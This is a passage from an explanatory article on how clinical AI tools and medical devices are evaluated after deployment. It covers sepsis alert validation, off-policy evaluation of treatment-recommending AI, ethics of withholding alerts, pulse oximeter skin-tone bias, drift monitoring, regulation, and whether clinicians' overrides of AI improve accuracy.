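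Even these results are hard to interpret, because the new version's alerts were live during the study. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient had signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected if a doctor had ordered a culture of a body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert could lead a doctor to do both, which would help make the prediction count as correct. It could also lead to treatment that prevented the organ failure, which would make a correct prediction count as wrong. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites, so probably neither effect was large, unless they cancelled out.

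The definition may also place the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. A model that raised an alarm five hours before that point would look impressive in a validation study, but its alarm would come two hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started treatment.

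### Judging treatments that nobody tried

Advice about treatment is harder to check than a prediction, because nobody can observe how the patient would have fared under a different treatment. The best-known dispute about such advice concerns the "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and colleagues published in 2018. It learned from intensive-care records how much fluid and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure to give patients with sepsis. The team estimated that its choices were better on average than doctors'. They also reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors' doses had happened to match its recommendations.

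Estimates of this kind, known as off-policy evaluation, often rely on importance weighting. The idea is to find past patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI would have done, then count those patients more heavily. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimator, which looks like this in slightly different notation:

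*V* = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *w*ₙ*R*ₙ

*w*ₙ = the product, over every decision *t*, of *p*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ÷ *q*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

*V* is the estimated value of following the AI's advice, and *N* is the number of past patients. *R*ₙ is the outcome for patient *n*, for example +100 for survival and −100 for death. At each decision, *s*ₜ is the patient's recorded condition and *a*ₜ is the treatment the doctor gave. The AI would choose that treatment with probability *p*, and doctors choose it for patients in that condition with probability *q*. The weight *w*ₙ is large when the AI would have been much more likely than doctors to choose the treatments that patient *n* received.

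This works well for a single decision. Suppose the AI always recommends one dose, and doctors give that dose to half of a group of similar patients. The patients who didn't receive it get a weight of zero, and those who did get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so that they represent the whole group.

When care involves many decisions, few patients receive the treatment the AI would have chosen every time. The patients Gottesman and colleagues studied spent an average of 13 four-hour periods in intensive care, with a new decision in each. If doctors had a one in two chance of matching the AI at each decision, they would match it throughout for only one in 8,192 patients who stayed 13 periods, and that patient would have a weight of 8,192. For a patient who stayed four periods, the chance would be one in 16. The estimate would therefore rest on a few patients, most of whom had short stays.

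Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a system much like the AI Clinician. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero, and those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 periods. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched 167 patients. Komorowski and Faisal were among the paper's 19 authors, so these warnings did not come only from opponents of the approach.

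The basic estimator gave values far outside the possible range of −100 to +100. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a common response, rescaling the weights so that they add up to one, and notes that a 2018 study used it to evaluate sepsis treatment. Rescaling keeps the answer within the possible range, but it introduces some bias and doesn't add any patients to the data. When Gottesman and colleagues used one rescaled method, the best policy appeared to be never giving anyone fluids or blood-pressure drugs. The only patients who matched that policy had received neither, and they were less ill to begin with.

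The finding that patients did best when their doctors agreed with the AI has a similar weakness. Gottesman and colleagues made the same comparison for their own system, for a policy that chose doses at random, and for one that never treated anyone. For all three, fewer patients died when doctors' doses were close to the recommended ones. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who are more likely to die, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to agree with doctors about the patients who survive.

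The past records contain too few relevant patients to show whether the AI Clinician's advice was bad. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do, because the records contain more patients who match those policies. This is sensible, but past records are therefore least useful for evaluating the advice that differs most from current practice, where an AI that made better decisions than doctors could help most.

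Larger datasets have not removed the problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated AI advice on drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, with data from 44,894 patients. It measured the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the patients' weights divided by the sum of their squared weights. For 100 patients, this is 100 if all the weights are equal, but only about 1.2 if one patient has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1. The stroke patients' effective sample size was 94, or 0.2% of their actual number. A commonly recommended minimum is 10%.

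### Ways to recover the evidence

The simplest remedy is to run the model silently, as in the EchoNext study, because doctors can't react to an output they don't see. But patients get no benefit from the model during that time, and the evidence starts to go out of date once the hospital switches it on. Another system can also contaminate the results. Wong and colleagues ran the first Epic model silently alongside the second, but the second model's alerts could still have changed the treatment and outcomes of the patients used to evaluate both models.

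A causal model estimates from the records what would have happened without the alert. In the example at the start of the section, 20 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated despite treatment. If an earlier trial showed that the treatment prevents 80% of deteriorations, then 20 ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 100 patients were in danger, and every alert was correct. If the treatment prevents only 60%, then 50 were in danger and half the alerts were false. The calculation doesn't put patients at risk, and anyone can see and challenge its assumption about how well the treatment works.

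Real cases need more assumptions, because doctors treat some flagged patients and not others. The analyst must know which treatments patients received and every important reason for giving them. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues argue in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) that health records are seldom complete enough for this, and that it is often impossible to tell how much a score influenced a doctor's decision. Leaving out the treated patients doesn't solve the problem, because doctors probably had reasons to think the untreated ones were at lower risk.

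Hospitals can also introduce a model ward by ward in random order. The wards still waiting show what happens without the alerts. The SCREEN trial of a sepsis alert did this, and according to Critical Care Reviews, the same software ran on the control wards with its alerts hidden. Patients on the same ward get the same care, and every ward eventually gets the model. However, each ward's period with the model comes after its period without it, so analysts must separate the model's effect from other changes over the same months. Once the last ward has joined, no ward is left for comparison when the model needs updating.

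Randomly withholding some alerts avoids both problems. Suppose the hospital in the opening example hid the alerts for ten of the 100 patients, and their doctors noticed nothing unusual. All ten would deteriorate, compared with about 18 of the other 90. The hospital would learn that the model was right and that the treatment worked. But treatment would have prevented eight of those ten deteriorations. Ten patients are also too few for a precise answer, since ten out of ten is compatible with a true predictive value as low as about 70%.

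Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues studied how many patients a hospital should hold out in this way when it needs fresh data to retrain a model. They write the total cost as:

total cost = *k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*)

Here *N* is the number of patients and *n* is the number held out. The average cost to a patient without a score is *k*₁, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost to a patient whose score comes from a model trained on the *n* held-out patients. Each extra patient held out loses the benefit of a score but makes the score slightly more accurate for the patients who receive one. These gains shrink as *n* grows, so at some point holding out another patient does more harm than good.

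### The ethics of withholding an alert

The obvious objection is that doctors should use any information that could help a patient, and held-out patients lose some of it for the benefit of others. Chislett and colleagues add that the usual justification for a randomised trial, that experts don't know which option is better, may not apply. Withholding a model known to help does harm, and there is no reason to use one known not to help. Asking for consent would ease the objection, but volunteers may differ from other patients, and a model retrained on their data could be less accurate for everyone else.

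Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that giving every patient a score also causes harm. As diseases and treatments change, an old model becomes less accurate, and retraining it on patients whose care it influenced can make it worse. Withholding scores from a small group confines most of the harm to that group, while the alternatives spread inaccurate scores across the whole population. Under their assumptions, the total harm from withholding scores grows more slowly than the population. If the population became 1,000 times larger, that harm could rise as little as 100-fold, compared with at least 1,000-fold for the alternatives they considered. This is a good argument about total harm, but it doesn't settle what a doctor owes an individual patient. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that where going without a score is intolerable for even one patient, hospitals will have to use a less accurate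 model.

The risk to the patient therefore matters a great deal. Chislett and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the reply, compare Epic's sepsis model with SPARRA, a Scottish model that estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission over the next year. They consider withholding SPARRA scores easier to defend, because the danger is rarely immediate and family doctors have plenty of other information. For the sepsis model, they say withholding scores would be a "gross violation" of research ethics, even with consent, because the patients are vulnerable and a delay could kill them.

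That judgement seems too strong for an alert that nobody has shown to work. In *Electronic health record-based clinical decision support alert for severe sepsis*, Downing, Rolnick and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital patients to a visible or silent alert. The visible alert did not significantly improve treatment, and hospital deaths within 30 days did not differ between the groups. The trial could have missed a small benefit, but the patients with silent alerts don't seem to have lost much. Without the trial, the hospital might have kept interrupting its staff with alerts that did little good.

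The best time to randomise is therefore when a hospital first introduces an alert, while its benefit is still uncertain. Once good trials show that a sepsis alert saves lives, hiding it becomes very hard to justify. A hospital could then withhold alerts only for patients who score just above the alert threshold, because they have the least to lose, but it would learn little about the patients with the highest scores.

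## How is a failing model noticed after release?

Most hospitals don't withhold alerts at random, so they learn about faults in medical software mainly from the people who use it. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too. Individual doctors and nurses can report problems but don't have to.

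Incident reports work well for a pump that stops or a screen that freezes, but poorly for errors clinicians can't detect, because someone has to suspect the device before reporting it. Suppose an AI finds no cancer on a woman's CT scan, and two years later she learns that she has pancreatic cancer. Her doctors have little reason to look up the AI's result on the old scan. Even if they do, one miss doesn't show that the model is failing, because a model with a sensitivity of 73% misses 27% of cancers when it works as designed. The FDA's public database of incident reports also doesn't record how often hospitals use each device, so 50 reports could mean one failure in a hundred uses or one in a million.

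### The pulse oximeter

The pulse oximeter, a widely used medical device, made errors that went largely unnoticed for decades. It is a fingertip clip that shines two wavelengths of light through the skin and estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. It is not an AI, but a nurse who sees a reading of 94% cannot tell from the display that the true figure is 87%. The definitive test uses a sample of arterial blood.

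Researchers first reported problems with pulse oximeters in people with darker skin nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The problem became widely recognised only in 2020, when a University of Michigan team compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. The table shows how often the blood sample had a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88%, when the oximeter read between 92% and 96%.

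| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

Doctors order arterial blood tests for patients they are worried about, so these rates may be higher than in patients generally. That alone wouldn't explain the gap between Black and White patients unless doctors chose them for the test differently.

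Even for Black patients in Michigan, only about one in nine of these readings hid a dangerously low level, so a nurse could see hundreds without noticing a pattern. Someone who compared the groups could have found it quickly. If each reading came from a different patient, about 165 pairs of measurements in each group would usually be enough to show a difference as large as the one in Michigan. The intensive care records held far more than that by 2015.

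In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) improved on this comparison by measuring skin tone with a light meter instead of relying on recorded race. They tested five oximeter models that England's National Health Service (NHS) had given to covid-19 patients to use at home. On average, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin.

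The NHS had told patients using oximeters at home to seek help at a reading of 94% or below. When patients' true oxygen level was 92% or lower, the oximeters still read above 94% in 1% to 27% of measurements for lighter skin and 8% to 62% for darker skin, depending on the model. The 903 patients studied were on ventilators in intensive care, so the rates at home could differ. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin, so a hospital that tracked only false alarms would have wrongly concluded that the devices worked better for them.

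Regulators have responded slowly. In 2013, the FDA recommended testing oximeters on a range of skin tones, but compliance was voluntary. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries for oximeters since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Some manufacturers may have done the tests without mentioning them in the summary.

The FDA warned about the accuracy of pulse oximeters in 2021 and later issued draft guidance asking manufacturers to test them across the range of skin pigmentation, according to MedTech Dive. That guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (FDA, 2025), was still a non-binding draft in April 2026. That month, the international standards body ISO (2026) published a new edition of its oximeter standard, with an annex on how to measure the effect of skin pigmentation.

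Agreeing on a pass mark is hard. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* compared 34 oximeters against the criteria that ISO and the FDA were expected to adopt, using groups of 24 participants. Twenty-one passed the expected ISO criteria, but only one passed the expected FDA criteria. Eighteen could pass or fail depending on which participants the researchers selected.

### Control samples and outside tests

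Hospital laboratories were dealing with errors that doctors can't see long before clinical AI oversight began. A doctor can't tell from a potassium result whether the analyser is faulty, so the laboratory regularly tests control material whose value it knows. Suppose the control contains 4.0 units of potassium and a healthy analyser's readings have a standard deviation of 0.1. About 99.7% of those readings will fall between 3.7 and 4.3, so a reading outside that range suggests a fault. If the analyser starts reading 0.2 too high, each control reading has only a 16% chance of exceeding 4.3, so the laboratory would need about six runs on average to notice.

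Laboratories therefore add more sensitive rules, such as stopping when two readings in a row fall more than two standard deviations from the known value on the same side. Any given pair of readings from the faulty analyser has a 25% chance of triggering this rule, compared with about 0.1% for an analyser that is working properly.

A laboratory can still report wrong results if its control material is mislabelled or has decayed. Proficiency testing guards against this by having an outside organisation send the same samples to many laboratories, which return their results without knowing the right answers. In the United States, laboratories usually receive five samples three times a year for regulated tests, and generally have to get at least four of the five right.

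The nearest equivalent of a control sample for an AI model is a fixed set of stored scans with confirmed diagnoses, which a hospital can run through the model again after every update. Most imaging models always give the same output for the same file, so a different output means that the software, its settings or the image processing has changed. But stored files bypass the scanner, so this test won't show whether the model misreads images from a new scanner. To check that, the hospital needs new scans of patients whose diagnoses another test has confirmed.

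A proficiency test for clinical AI would send recent cases to many hospitals and keep the confirmed diagnoses secret. The organiser would have to replace the cases regularly, or developers could train their models on them. The test could reveal that one hospital's installation gives different answers from everyone else's, but it would reveal less about how well the model performs on that hospital's own patients.

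### EchoNext-Mini at a second hospital

Otabor and colleagues used both kinds of check to test EchoNext-Mini. They first ran the model on the public test set released with it, as a laboratory runs a control. Its AUC matched the published value for 10 of its 12 outputs, and the other two were very close. Any loss of accuracy at the new hospital, in Boston, was therefore unlikely to come from a mistake in installing the model.

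| What the model detects | AUC on its own test set | AUC at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 0.820 | 0.790 |
| Aortic stenosis | 0.859 | 0.783 |
| Thickened heart wall | 0.734 | 0.679 |
| Leaking mitral valve | 0.806 | 0.806 |

The overall AUC fell only slightly, and five of the 11 conditions stayed within 0.01 of their original values. The model did much worse on aortic stenosis. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, then at a specificity of 75% this drop in AUC would reduce sensitivity from about 80% to 67%. A hospital that monitored only the model's main output could easily overlook it. Incomplete echocardiogram reports didn't explain the drop, since the AUC barely changed when the researchers used only patients whose valve had a recorded grade or measurement.

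The inflated probabilities had a different origin. The model overestimated the risk of every individual condition on its own test set as well as in Boston, so the fault was present at release. The researchers corrected it with an adjustment that is easiest to write in odds, where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability:

corrected odds = model's odds × π ÷ (1 − π)

Here π is the share of patients in the training data who had the condition. If π is 5%, the adjustment multiplies the odds by 0.053. A predicted risk of 40% has odds of 0.667, which become 0.035, or a risk of 3.4%. A predicted risk of 80% becomes 17%. A hospital that flagged patients at 50% would have to lower its threshold to 5% to keep flagging the same people.

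This correction takes little work because it needs no outcomes from the new hospital, and it fixed most of the problem. For three conditions, including a weak main pumping chamber, the average prediction was still five or six percentage points too high. For fluid around the heart, the corrected predictions were still slightly worse than giving every patient the average risk. Recalibrating with the second hospital's own echocardiograms fixed the remaining errors.

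Neither method improved the model's ranking of patients, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same number leaves their order unchanged. The AUC for aortic stenosis stayed at 0.78. Recalibration can bring predicted risks in line with how often the disease actually occurs, but if a model has become worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones, only a better model or better inputs can fix that.

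The ranking was still useful. If the hospital could scan only 10% of these patients, scanning those with the highest scores would find 19% of the structural heart disease, compared with 10% if it chose at random. The gain in practice would be smaller, because doctors already try to scan the sickest patients first.

### Monitoring without outcomes

Otabor and colleagues had an echocardiogram for every patient, but a hospital using a model day to day usually doesn't. The hospital still needs to watch for drift, a change over time in patients, equipment or practice that alters the model's accuracy. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that an unchanged model can start behaving differently because of new devices, new coding systems or a change in how common the disease is. Hospitals can look for signs of drift without knowing which patients have the disease.

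| What the hospital watches | Assumption | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's inputs | A harmful change will alter the inputs | The same inputs come to mean something different |
| The distribution of its scores | A loss of accuracy will shift the scores | Lost sensitivity for a rare disease |
| Accuracy estimated from its confidence | Its probabilities are still calibrated | Confident mistakes |
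| Disagreement between models | The models fail on different patients | Mistakes the models share |

A hospital can compare recent inputs, such as patients' ages or the brightness of their scans, with those from a reference period. A common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 50,000 patients in each period, a gap of less than one percentage point can be statistically significant. If the share of patients under 60 rose from 40% to 41%, the test would raise an alarm, though the change would probably be harmless. Testing many inputs also increases false alarms. A hospital that tested each of REDMOD's 40 texture measurements every week at the usual 5% level would get two false alarms a week on average, even if none of the measurements had changed.

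A test that looks for changes in a model's inputs can miss a failing model. Suppose a model predicts deaths from hospital records, and a new drug halves the death rate among patients whose records look the same as before. The test finds no change in the inputs, but the model now predicts twice as many deaths as occur.

Tracking the share of patients a model flags is simple and can expose large failures. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's first sepsis model because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patient population and the model was raising false alerts. Laboratories similarly track the average of all their patients' sodium results, because an overnight jump is more likely to come from the analyser than from the patients.

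Tracking the total number of flags is almost useless for noticing that a model has started missing a rare cancer. If 100 of 100,000 scans show cancer, a model with REDMOD's sensitivity of 73% and specificity of 81% flags about 19,054 scans, including 73 of the cancers. If its sensitivity falls to 60%, it flags 19,041. Chance alone typically moves the total by more than 100 in either direction, so nobody could notice a drop of 13. A fall in specificity to 75% would be obvious, because it would add about 6,000 flags.

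**Confidence.** If a model's probabilities are calibrated, the hospital can add them up to estimate how many patients are ill. It can estimate sensitivity in the same way:

estimated sensitivity = sum of probabilities for flagged patients ÷ sum of probabilities for all patients

The method assumes that the model's predicted risks are calibrated, so it can't be relied on when calibration has failed. Applied to EchoNext-Mini's uncorrected scores in Boston, it would have estimated that about 18,500 of the 45,878 patients had aortic stenosis, when about 2,300 did. It also can't find a tumour that the model scores as very unlikely, because a cancer with a predicted risk of 0.1% adds only 0.001 to the estimated number of cases.

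When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 8% of scans, their error rates must add up to at least 8%, so a rise in disagreement is a good reason to investigate. But if both models miss the same 13 cancers because of a new scanner, they will agree on all 13, and comparing their answers won't reveal the errors. Shared errors cause the same problem in latent-class models, and they are especially likely when models are trained on similar data.

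A clinician can take the place of the second model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that clinicians make their own judgement before or alongside the AI's, and that hospitals treat disagreement as a safety signal. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an NHS trust studied such disagreements while introducing software that detects fractures. The method suits fractures because an expert can usually settle a disagreement by looking at the X-ray again. Radiologists are expected to disagree with REDMOD, which detects what they can't see, so the method suits it much less well.

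*Complementary Vulnerabilities* also proposes tracking how often the clinician and the model are both wrong. This would reveal shared errors only when someone later learns the right answer.

### The cost of waiting for confirmed cases

To know that sensitivity has fallen, a hospital has to count confirmed cases and check how many the model caught. Suppose a cancer model's sensitivity has dropped from 73% to 60%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop and a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of confirmed cancers it needs is:

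*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.73 × 0.27) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40)) ÷ (0.73 − 0.60)]² ≈ 78

The 1.645 sets the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. At one cancer per 1,000 scans, 78 cancers would require about 78,000 scans. A hospital that reads 20,000 suitable scans a year would need almost four years to accumulate them. It would then have to wait for the last cancers to be diagnosed, and REDMOD's flags came a median of 475 days before diagnosis. In total, this would take more than five years, during which the model would miss about 13 cancers that it would previously have caught.

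Even this is optimistic, because it treats the original 73% as exact. REDMOD detected 46 of 63 cancers, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 61% to 82%. A hospital that measured its own starting value would need about 162 cancers from before the change and 162 from after it.

The hospital could save time by updating the evidence after every confirmed cancer instead of waiting for all 78. In a sequential test, the hospital keeps a running total, adding 0.39 for each cancer the model missed and subtracting 0.20 for each one it caught. It concludes that sensitivity has fallen if the total reaches 2.77, and that it hasn't if the total drops to −1.56. With the same error risks as the fixed test, this would take roughly 50 cancers on average if sensitivity had fallen to 60%, though an unlucky run could take more than 78.

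Hospitals can also pool their results. Twenty hospitals of the same size would read 78,000 scans in about ten weeks, but they would wait just as long for diagnoses. Pooling works if the fault is in the software they all use. If the fault is in one hospital's new scanner, sensitivity across the group falls only from 73% to about 72%, which is too small a drop to notice.

A hospital can avoid waiting for diagnoses by choosing patients at random, regardless of the model's output, and giving them a definitive test straight away. This random audit also avoids verification bias. The number of tests needed to find 78 cases depends on how common the disease is.

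| Share of audited patients with the disease | Definitive tests needed for 78 cases |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 78,000 |
| 1% | 7,800 |
| 4% | 1,950 |
| 10% | 780 |

In a clinic where 4% of patients have aortic stenosis, the audit would need 1,950 echocardiograms. The model flags 27% of patients, who would have an echocardiogram anyway, so the audit would add about 1,420 scans. A clinic that recorded 10,000 ECGs a year and audited one patient in five would finish the audit in about a year. Waiting for missed patients to fall ill instead could take much longer.

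An audit can't do this for pancreatic cancer at the stage REDMOD is meant to detect, because no definitive test exists and 78,000 biopsies would be out of the question anyway. A better option is to wait for diagnoses and check earlier scans. Whenever a patient is diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, the hospital can run the current model on any CT scans from the previous three years, much as REDMOD's developers did. A health system with 80 such patients a year could repeat the 78-case test annually.

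This look-back would reveal whether a software update had made the model worse. It would take longer to reveal a problem with a new scanner, because the old scans came from the old scanner. If the model was already in use when the patients had those scans, its alerts may have affected who was diagnosed and when.

### Who is watching

In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, extended its problem-reporting network to errors involving AI (ECRI, 2026). By November it had begun receiving reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Clinicians' reports could help ECRI spot patterns across hospitals, but someone still has to notice an error before it can be reported.

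The FDA contract that ECRI announced on December 3, 2026 could do more for undetectable errors, because its purpose is to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. When ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the work in November, ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method, and he gave no timetable. NSF, a testing and certification organisation, lists the FDA's guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime among the agency's second-priority documents for fiscal 2026.

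British and European law puts more of the duty on manufacturers. Since June 2025, companies selling medical devices in Great Britain have had to follow a plan for collecting safety data after release and report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. The EU has similar rules and also requires manufacturers to report a significant rise in less serious incidents. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that Britain, the EU and the United States all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey expects this to help patients only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.

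A manufacturer can fully meet these legal duties and still not know that its model's sensitivity has fallen, because it often never learns what happened to the patients whose scans the model read. The hospital or a cancer registry may know, but neither necessarily has a record of the model's output. Unless someone links the outputs to the patients' outcomes, the fall can go unnoticed.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil does not name the review, so it is hard to check how the studies were chosen or what counted as formal. Some of the hospitals may also have had oversight that the studies didn't mention. The finding suggests that oversight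 after launch is neglected, but it is weaker evidence of how many hospitals monitor their models.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent, built into a health-record system, that its developers monitor continuously through controlled experiments, technical checks and clinician feedback. The paper cites a review of 35 frameworks for governing clinical AI but says that working examples remain rare. Its system shows that continuous monitoring is feasible, but clinician feedback will mostly expose mistakes that clinicians can recognise. A model like REDMOD would therefore also need linked diagnoses or audits.

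Monitoring achieves little unless someone can act on the results. Schabacker advises hospitals to settle in advance who has the authority to take a device out of use. Health Data Management adds that someone must also decide when it is safe to bring the device back. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes giving named people the power to pause a tool and requiring them to order a new audit after any major update or safety signal. When clinicians can't detect an error, these people may have to decide whether to pause a tool because of an unexplained shift in its scores, years before there are enough confirmed cases to show whether patients were at risk. If they pause a good model, the disease it would have found will be missed again.

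## Can clinicians tell which AI outputs to override?

Pausing a tool affects every patient it would have assessed. A clinician can instead keep using the tool and override it in individual cases. Overriding makes care safer only if the clinician picks the right cases.

### When overriding helps

A clinician who accepts every output is exactly as accurate as the AI. Overrides change the total:

team accuracy = AI accuracy + share of cases where an override corrects the AI − share of cases where an override spoils a right answer

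On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the AI's answer means giving the opposite one, so every override either corrects an error or introduces one. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right.

Suppose an AI is right in 770 of 1,000 cases and a clinician overrides 200 of its outputs at random. About 46 of those overrides will correct an error and about 154 will introduce one, so accuracy falls from 77% to about 66%.

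A clinician with some skill will override wrong outputs more often than right ones. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its wrong outputs that the clinician overrides, and *s* is the share of its right outputs that the clinician overrides, then:

team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *s*

Overriding helps only if *c* ÷ *s* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). The better the AI, the harder this is.

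| AI accuracy | How many times likelier the clinician must be to override a wrong output than a right one |
|---|---|
| 77% | More than 3.3 |
| 90% | More than 9 |
| 95% | More than 19 |
| 99% | More than 99 |

When an error is undetectable and the clinician has no other information about the patient, wrong outputs look the same as right ones. The clinician therefore overrides both equally often, which lowers accuracy if the AI is right more than half the time.

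Accuracy is a poor guide when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. In the first section's ECG example, a cardiologist who dismissed all 270 flags would raise accuracy from 75% to 96% but miss 30 patients with aortic stenosis. Dismissing the flags makes sense only if missing a case is less than eight times as bad as ordering an unnecessary echocardiogram.

The "more than half" rule also changes when a question has more than two possible answers, because an override can then replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Overrides improve accuracy only if they correct more wrong answers than the number of right answers they make wrong.

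### How often clinicians' overrides are right

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a formal version of this condition. A clinician answers first, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer, keeping the first one if the AI agrees with it. If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, the pair will be more accurate than either alone only when more than half of the overrides are right.

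They also counted how clinicians responded to AI advice in seven studies, five of which used a simulated AI. In the table, an override means the clinician disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer. The last column comes from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
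| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

In the first four studies, the AI was better than the clinicians, fewer than half of the overrides were right, and clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly better than the AI, and clinicians with AI did better than either alone.

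Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians in the first four studies lost accuracy mainly by sticking to their own answers. Clinicians who had been wrong kept their answer against a right AI 59% to 84% of the time. Asking for an answer before showing the AI's may have encouraged this. Campagner and colleagues instead explain the results as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But clinicians who had been right kept their answer against a wrong AI 85% to 91% of the time.

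### Averages across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in 2024 when they pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI in many fields. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination of human and AI gained 0.46 when the human was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might suggest the problem was fading.

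An update makes that less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

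In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and likewise found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians using AI rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they saw the case first. This is in tension with the common advice that clinicians should form their own view before seeing the AI's. Committing to an answer first may protect clinicians from bad advice, but it may also make them more likely to dismiss good advice.

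*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, is more positive, since most of its studies reported benefits from teaming. The findings conflict partly because of what the teams are compared with, since a team can beat an unaided doctor and still do worse than the AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The researchers suggested that the physicians may have prompted GPT-4 badly or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but didn't test either explanation.

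*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Eight pathologists read 658 cases twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. With AI, their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and they agreed with one another more often.

Harm from wrong advice must have been fairly uncommon in this trial. The pathologists made about 440 errors in 5,264 readings with AI, against about 880 without it. Even if they would have read all 440 of those cases correctly alone, the AI would have spoiled only one in ten of their correct unaided readings. They surely also misread some of those cases without it, so the true share is lower. The trial shows that pathologists did better with the AI than without it, but this gain can't show whether overriding the AI made them more accurate than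 the AI alone.

### Why good advice can make a radiologist worse

The most detailed explanation comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Each of the 227 radiologists they recruited read chest X-rays under four conditions, in random order. In one, the radiologist saw only the X-ray. The other three added the AI's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both.

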